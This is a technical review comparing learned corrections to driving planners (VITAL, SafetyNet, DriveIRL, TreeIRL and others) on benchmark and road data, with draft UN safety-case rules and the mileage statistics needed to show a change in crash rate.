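On NAVSIM, adding this step raised the collision score from 98.2 to 98.7, road compliance from 94.5 to 96.8 and the overall score from 86.9 to 89.9. The collision gain equals about 60 fewer crashes with road users in 12,000 scenes. This gain is larger than the 0.3-point range across TransFuser's training runs, but the paper gives only one result for each version, so part of it may be chance.

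Results on nuScenes give less support to the refinement. The complete system had an average open-loop collision rate of 0.76% over six seconds, compared with 0.90% for the original MomAD. A version with the refinement but no memory of earlier plans had a rate of 0.92%. The original MomAD uses earlier plans, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the refinement, but most of the improvement on nuScenes seems to come from better use of that memory.

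### VITAL: a bounded correction to a frozen planner

VITAL, a system by Liang and colleagues, allows a more direct comparison because its base planner stays the same. The group first trained this planner by imitation, then froze it and trained a small network to correct it. The planner takes the current front camera image, the car's motion and a navigation command as input, and turns random numbers into a trajectory in one or more generation steps.

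The correction network outputs the six numbers described earlier, which set the size of smooth shifts. Its limits of 1 metre and 0.2 radians allow a centred car to cross its lane line.

Training used scenes in which the base plan scored below 90. In each scene, the algorithm tried pairs of equal and opposite random changes to the six numbers. If a shift to the left raised the NAVSIM score and the same shift to the right lowered it, the network learned to shift left. The method needs only the scores, so it works even though a small shift can change a score from 1 to 0. The scorer evaluated 409,600 trial plans in total during training.

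The reward was the NAVSIM score minus a penalty for doing worse than the base plan on collisions, road compliance, time to collision or driving direction. The penalty increased automatically if the average drop on any of these measures exceeded 0.1 percentage points.

The group tested VITAL with one generation step, which takes about 150 milliseconds including image processing, and with ten steps, which take about 490 milliseconds. The correction itself adds no measurable delay.

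| Planner | Collision score | Road compliance | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, no correction | 98.6 | 98.0 | 84.1 | 90.2 |
| One step, with correction | 98.7 | 98.5 | 84.8 | 90.8 |
| Ten steps, no correction | 98.6 | 98.1 | 84.1 | 90.3 |
| Ten steps, with correction | 98.6 | 98.7 | 85.0 | 91.0 |

The correction mainly kept the car on the road and improved its progress. With one step, the gain in road compliance equals about 60 of the 12,000 scenes. The collision score rose by 0.1 points, but with rounding the true change could be anything from almost zero to 0.2 points, or about 24 scenes. With ten steps, the rounded collision score did not change. Zheng and colleagues note that NAVSIM's test set comes from only 136 longer recordings, so many scenes resemble one another and the sample is effectively smaller than 12,000.

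The evidence for an overall gain is stronger. Liang and colleagues trained the correction three times at each of four settings, and the average overall score rose at all four. Adding about 3,900 difficult scenes to the training set increased the average gain from 1.2 to 1.6 points. Weakening the penalty on large corrections made little difference.

Some improvement is expected because the correction was trained on the same formula that NAVSIM uses for the test. The base planner's collision score was already 98.6, which left little room for improvement, and avoiding some of the remaining crashes probably required hard braking or a different manoeuvre, which a 1-metre correction cannot provide. By contrast, a car that slightly crosses the road edge may need a shift of only a few centimetres.

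The two-stage test gave a less favourable result. Liang and colleagues ran the same planners on navhard without retraining them:

| Planner | First stage | Second stage | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, no correction | 82.3 | 47.1 | 38.5 |
| One step, with correction | 83.3 | 46.2 | 38.6 |
| Ten steps, no correction | 82.3 | 47.3 | 38.6 |
| Ten steps, with correction | 82.9 | 46.3 | 38.1 |

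The correction improved the first plan but made the follow-up plans slightly worse. It was trained only on single plans in replayed traffic, and it cannot replace a manoeuvre that no longer suits the situation.

The corrected one-step planner's collision score dropped from 97.6 in the first stage to 82.2 in the second. The planner is therefore much less reliable when it starts away from the human driver's route, although flaws in the synthetic images may account for part of the drop. The group does not report the second-stage collision score without the correction, so the correction's effect in that stage can't be measured from these results.

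### Why these bases provide less assurance

Across these NAVSIM experiments, adding a correction changed the collision score by between −0.9 and +0.8 points. Both extremes come from *ResAD*, which compared the correction with a network that predicted the whole trajectory. When the correction was added to a learned plan, the change was between zero and +0.5 points. Adding a correction can therefore help a learned planner avoid some collisions, but it does not guarantee this.

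The case for correcting PDM-Closed rests on the collision check it runs in every planning cycle, not on its NAVSIM score. Engineers can inspect this check and use it to calculate the chosen plan's clearance. If the forecasts are right, a small bound on the correction preserves most of that clearance.

A constant-speed plan has no such check. Its clearance is zero whenever something is in the way, so the clearance bound guarantees nothing when the car needs to react. NS-Plan's physics-based trajectory is better because it can follow a decision to stop, but that decision depends on a perception network and on rules from a language model. The vehicle model guarantees only that a car could drive the uncorrected trajectory.

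VITAL's frozen planner has been tested, but the deployed system doesn't check either the nominal plan or the corrected one for collisions. The planner's collision score of 98.6 is equivalent to an at-fault crash with a road user in about one scene in 70. The test uses difficult scenes without replanning, so this is not a crash rate for ordinary driving. It does mean that some nominal plans are unsafe, and the bound on corrections keeps the car close to those plans too.

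The correction may also fail in the same scenes as the base planner. VITAL's correction network receives the base planner's internal signals and planned trajectory, the car's motion and the navigation command, but it does not process the camera image itself. If the base planner misses a pedestrian, the correction network has no other way to detect that pedestrian.

A developer could shrink the correction bound to match each learned plan's measured clearance, or add a safety filter. The safety argument would then depend on the clearance measurement or the filter, and on the obstacle detection each uses, rather than on having a base plan to correct.

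## Evidence from vehicles on public roads and from safety cases

There are no known collision figures for vehicles on public roads that apply a learned correction to a rule-based plan. Waymo and NVIDIA both describe running separate checks on the output of a learned planner instead. Another company could be using a learned correction without disclosing it, since public overviews omit most of the engineering.

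A few published studies come close to testing a learned correction to a rule-based plan on public roads. *RLPP* (Ghignone, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) added a learned correction to a pure-pursuit controller and ran it on a scale racing car. CR-HRL and ResAD have also run on real vehicles, but CR-HRL's abstract gives no collision rate and ResAD has no rule-based plan to correct. For full-size cars in city traffic, the nearest evidence comes from learned planners combined with rule-based checks or classical search.

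### SafetyNet

In *SafetyNet*, Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) let a learned planner drive a car in downtown San Francisco and used rules to check its plans. They worked at Level 5, a self-driving division of Toyota's Woven Planet. Their planner replaces a rule-based planner rather than correcting its plans, and they trained it to imitate human driving from 300 hours of data.

A rule-based layer then tests each trajectory in three ways:

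- It compares the planned acceleration, curvature and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) with limits from vehicle tests.
- It rejects plans that run a red light or stop sign, ignore another vehicle's right of way or leave the road surface.
- It looks for overlaps with the predicted positions of other road users, and for gaps that are too short in distance or time.

If the learned plan passes every test, the car follows it. Otherwise, the layer generates alternatives along the lane that hold a speed, keep a distance or stop. From those that pass the same tests, it picks the one closest to the learned plan. For example, if the learned plan cuts a corner at 6 m/s and crosses the kerb, the layer might select a plan that follows the lane at 6 m/s instead of one that stops. This is the reverse of a learned correction to a rule-based plan, because here the rules modify the learned plan.

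Vitelli and colleagues tested the planner in closed-loop simulation, where other cars followed their recorded paths but could slow down to avoid a crash. The table shows events per 1,000 miles.

| Event | Learned planner alone | With the rule-based layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close call | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Driving much more slowly than the human did | 213.9 | 277.0 |

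The layer prevented 95% of collisions but made the driving more hesitant. Collisions still occurred once per 217 miles, although this figure includes any pass within 5 centimetres. Collisions stayed close to zero even when the planner had trained on less than 50 hours of driving, which suggests that the rules provided most of the protection.

The group's results show that rules made a learned planner safer. They did not test a rule-based planner on its own, so the results don't show whether the combination was safer than rules alone. A test of a learned correction would have to include that comparison.

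Some collisions remained because the layer did not limit how close the car could drive to the lane boundary. In one simulated failure, the car was near the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and the fallback plan could no longer keep a comfortable distance.

The road test covered more than 150 miles, with safety drivers on board. The rule-based layer was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time. Vitelli and colleagues do not report a collision or takeover rate for the road test. Even at the simulated rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, the car would have had a 50% chance of driving 150 miles without a collision.

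### DriveIRL and TreeIRL

*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes a different combination of rules and learning, tested in Las Vegas for the self-driving company Motional. In this planner, DriveIRL, hand-written rules generate 50 to 150 trajectories with steady accelerations between −5 and 1.5 m/s². A filter removes the unsafe ones, and a network picks the most human-like of the rest. The researchers trained the network by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from recorded driving what human drivers were trying to achieve.

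The filter simulates the car following a trajectory for one second and then braking at 2.5 m/s², while the vehicle ahead brakes at 3.5 m/s². It rejects the trajectory if the gap would ever fall below 1.5 metres. If both vehicles are travelling at 10 m/s and the plan is to hold that speed, the car would need 33.5 metres to stop, including the distance it covers while its brakes build up, and the vehicle ahead would need 14.3 metres. The filter therefore requires a gap of about 21 metres, slightly more than the IDM's target gap of 18 metres at this speed with the settings given earlier.

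The network acts after the filter but can only choose from trajectories that passed it, so it cannot undo the check. A correction added after the same filter could move the car into a gap that the filter would have rejected.

In 3,000 simulated ten-second scenes, the collision rate was 0.5% for the IDM (about 15 collisions), 0.3% for DriveIRL without its filter (about 9) and 0.1% with it (about 3). With so few collisions, the difference between the IDM and DriveIRL without its filter may be due to chance.

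On the Las Vegas Strip, the safety driver took over twice because of undesired behaviour in 8.8 autonomous miles without the filter, and never for that reason in 6.9 miles with it. At the rate seen without the filter, there would be about a one-in-five chance of driving 6.9 miles with no such takeover, so the test was too short to show a benefit.

*TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a later Motional study, provides much more road data. It replaced DriveIRL's trajectory generator with a tree search, a classical method that simulates many sequences of speed changes and explores the most promising ones further. The search can drive the car without the network by executing its own best trajectory. In TreeIRL, the network chooses from 100 of the search's candidates. Comparing the two versions shows what a learned part added to a largely classical planner on public roads, although this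 network selects a plan rather than correcting one.

Tomov and colleagues point out that road collisions "will always be 0" in such tests because the safety driver takes over first, so they counted takeovers instead. The numbers below are calculated from their mileages and miles per takeover.

| Planner | Autonomous miles | Safety takeovers | Takeovers to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead or one cutting in |
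|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search alone | 115.8 | 15 | 2 |
| DriveIRL without its filter | 64.3 | 45 | 37 |
| DriveIRL with its filter | 87.9 | 13 | 3 |
| TreeIRL | 268.4 | 15 | 0 |

The filter reduced DriveIRL's takeovers to avoid a collision from more than one every two miles to one every 29 miles, but the test team flagged the filtered car for driving too slowly about twice as often.

Adding the network to the tree search cut safety takeovers from one every 7.7 miles to one every 17.9. If takeovers are independent, the true rate for the search alone is between 1.1 and 4.7 times TreeIRL's, with 95% confidence. The evidence on collisions is weaker because it rests on two takeovers, both with the search alone. If the two planners had the same underlying rate, there would be a chance of about 9% that both takeovers occurred with the search alone.

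Takeovers also depend on the safety driver's judgement. In many of the takeovers that Tomov and colleagues replayed in simulation, the car would have avoided a collision without the driver's intervention. Across 717 difficult scenes in a detailed simulator, the car ran into something in 4% of runs with the search alone and 3% with TreeIRL. In a separate set of 134 nuPlan scenes where another vehicle cuts in sharply, the network reduced collisions from 31% to 19%.

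These results suggest that a learned component can make a classical planner safer when it chooses among that planner's candidates. They apply only to speed control along the centre of a lane, because the search does not plan steering around obstacles.

### What operators disclose

Waymo uses a learned model to produce trajectories, and its *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate layer on the car that verifies them. According to *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), also from Waymo, this layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. The layer is "AI-based" and uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, so unlike SafetyNet's check, it is not purely rule-based.

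Waymo has driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. Its safety record reflects the whole system, including the sensors, maps and driving model, so the record cannot show how many collisions the validation layer prevented. It also provides no evidence about corrections to a rule-based plan.

The chipmaker NVIDIA supplies driving software to other companies. Its *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes a similar division, in which independent safety checks accompany NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving model.

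Tesla has moved further from rules. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla replaced its older code with an end-to-end system, in which a learned model turns sensor data into driving decisions. It also argues that people exaggerate Waymo's reliance on handwritten rules.

### What the new UN rules require

A manufacturer that wanted to sell a car with a corrected planner would have to justify the complete system to regulators. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN forum for vehicle standards adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. It is not yet in force. Under a United Nations (2026) notification dated 30 July, participating countries have six months to object, and the regulation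 fails if more than a fifth of them do.

The draft UN rules on automated driving systems centre on a safety case, a structured set of claims with arguments and evidence for each. According to Inside Global Tech's summary of the draft, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A system could therefore fail even if a learned correction halved a poor base planner's crash rate, and could pass even if the correction made an excellent planner slightly worse.

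Session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe the UN rules as relying more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring in service than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation* adds that manufacturers must combine simulation, controlled tests and real-world data. Existing European Union law on driverless vehicles requires documents showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk during its lifetime, including after any update.

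Three related industry standards are UL 4600, on safety cases for autonomous products; ISO/PAS 8800, on artificial intelligence in road vehicles; and ISO 21448, on hazards that arise without a malfunction. ISO 21448 would cover a correction that steers too close to a kerb, because the software could be running exactly as written.

### Which evidence carries over from the base planner

A company with a well-tested base planner could reuse safety-case claims about the parts of the system that the correction does not change, but it would need new support for claims about the combined output.

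| Claim | Does the base planner's evidence still apply? |
|---|---|
| The software detects other road users in time | Mostly, if the sensors and detection software stay the same |
| The nominal plan keeps a stated clearance | Only in situations like those in the base planner's tests |
| The correction stays within its bound | No, but engineers can prove this from the limiter's code |
| The car can follow the final plan accurately | No, because the corrected plan may be harder to follow |
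| The safety filter stops unsafe plans | Yes, if it checks the plan after the correction and its assumptions still hold |
| The car is at least as safe as a careful human driver | No, because this depends on everything the corrected car does |

The second claim is easy to get wrong because of the measure mismatch described earlier. If the correction takes the car to positions that were rare in the base planner's tests, the company needs to test the base planner from those positions too, even though the planner's code has not changed.

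If engineers prove that the limiter never passes on a correction larger than 30 centimetres, that proof still holds after they retrain the network. A measured collision rate, however, applies only to the combination of base planner and correction that produced it. A learned correction therefore has an advantage over a learned replacement for the planner, because part of its safety case remains valid after the network is retrained. That part is useful only where the clearance is larger than the correction limit and the tracking error combined.

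### How many miles a test needs

The overall crash rate is the hardest claim to support, because crashes are rare. If a car crashes at a constant rate λ per mile, its chance of driving m miles without a crash is

chance of no crash = e^(−λm)

If crashes are independent and occur at a rate of 3/m per mile, the chance of driving m miles without one is about 5%. So after m miles with no crash, the 95% upper limit on the crash rate is about 3/m per mile. The same calculation applies to takeovers. TreeIRL's 268 miles without a takeover to avoid a collision are consistent with a true rate as high as one such takeover every 89 miles.

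Suppose a base planner crashes once per million miles. To show that the corrected planner crashes no more often, a company would need 3 million miles without a crash. A corrected planner exactly as safe as the base planner would have a 5% chance of driving that far without crashing, and one that crashed half as often would have a 22% chance.

A fairer test drives both versions and compares their crash counts. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 95% confidence level, each version needs about

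miles = 7.84 × (old rate + new rate)/(old rate − new rate)²

If the correction halves a rate of one crash per million miles, the comparison needs 47 million miles from each version. If it prevents only a tenth of the crashes, the comparison needs about 1.5 billion miles from each. Even if Waymo's entire driving record had used just two versions of the software, it would be large enough for the first comparison but far too small for the second.

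Frequent updates make this harder. The table is for a company with 100 cars that each drive 100 miles a day without a crash. It shows the lowest crash rate the company could demonstrate for one version before the next replaces it.

| Time between updates | Miles per version | 95% upper limit on the crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 70,000 | One per 23,000 miles |
| One month | 300,000 | One per 100,000 miles |
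| One year | 3.65 million | One per 1.2 million miles |

The company could add up the miles from all its versions, but this assumes they are equally safe. Suppose it updates the correction monthly, and one of the year's twelve versions crashes once per 100,000 miles while the others never crash. The average over the year would be about one crash per 1.2 million miles, even though the bad version crashes twelve times as often as that. The bad version would have a 5% chance of finishing its month without a crash, so the company might never notice it.

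Comparing the same situations with and without the correction would require far fewer miles. The car already computes the nominal plan in every cycle, so engineers can record it alongside the corrected plan. They can then select the stretches where the correction noticeably changed the car's motion and simulate each stretch both ways. They have to select by the accumulated change in position and speed, because many tiny corrections can add up to a large one.

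With this method, the result depends on the simulator. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft global rules require evidence that a manufacturer's simulation tools are credible. Tomov and colleagues found that their planners differed only slightly in simulated collisions but differed a lot in takeovers on the road, so a company would need to check its simulated results against road data before relying on them.
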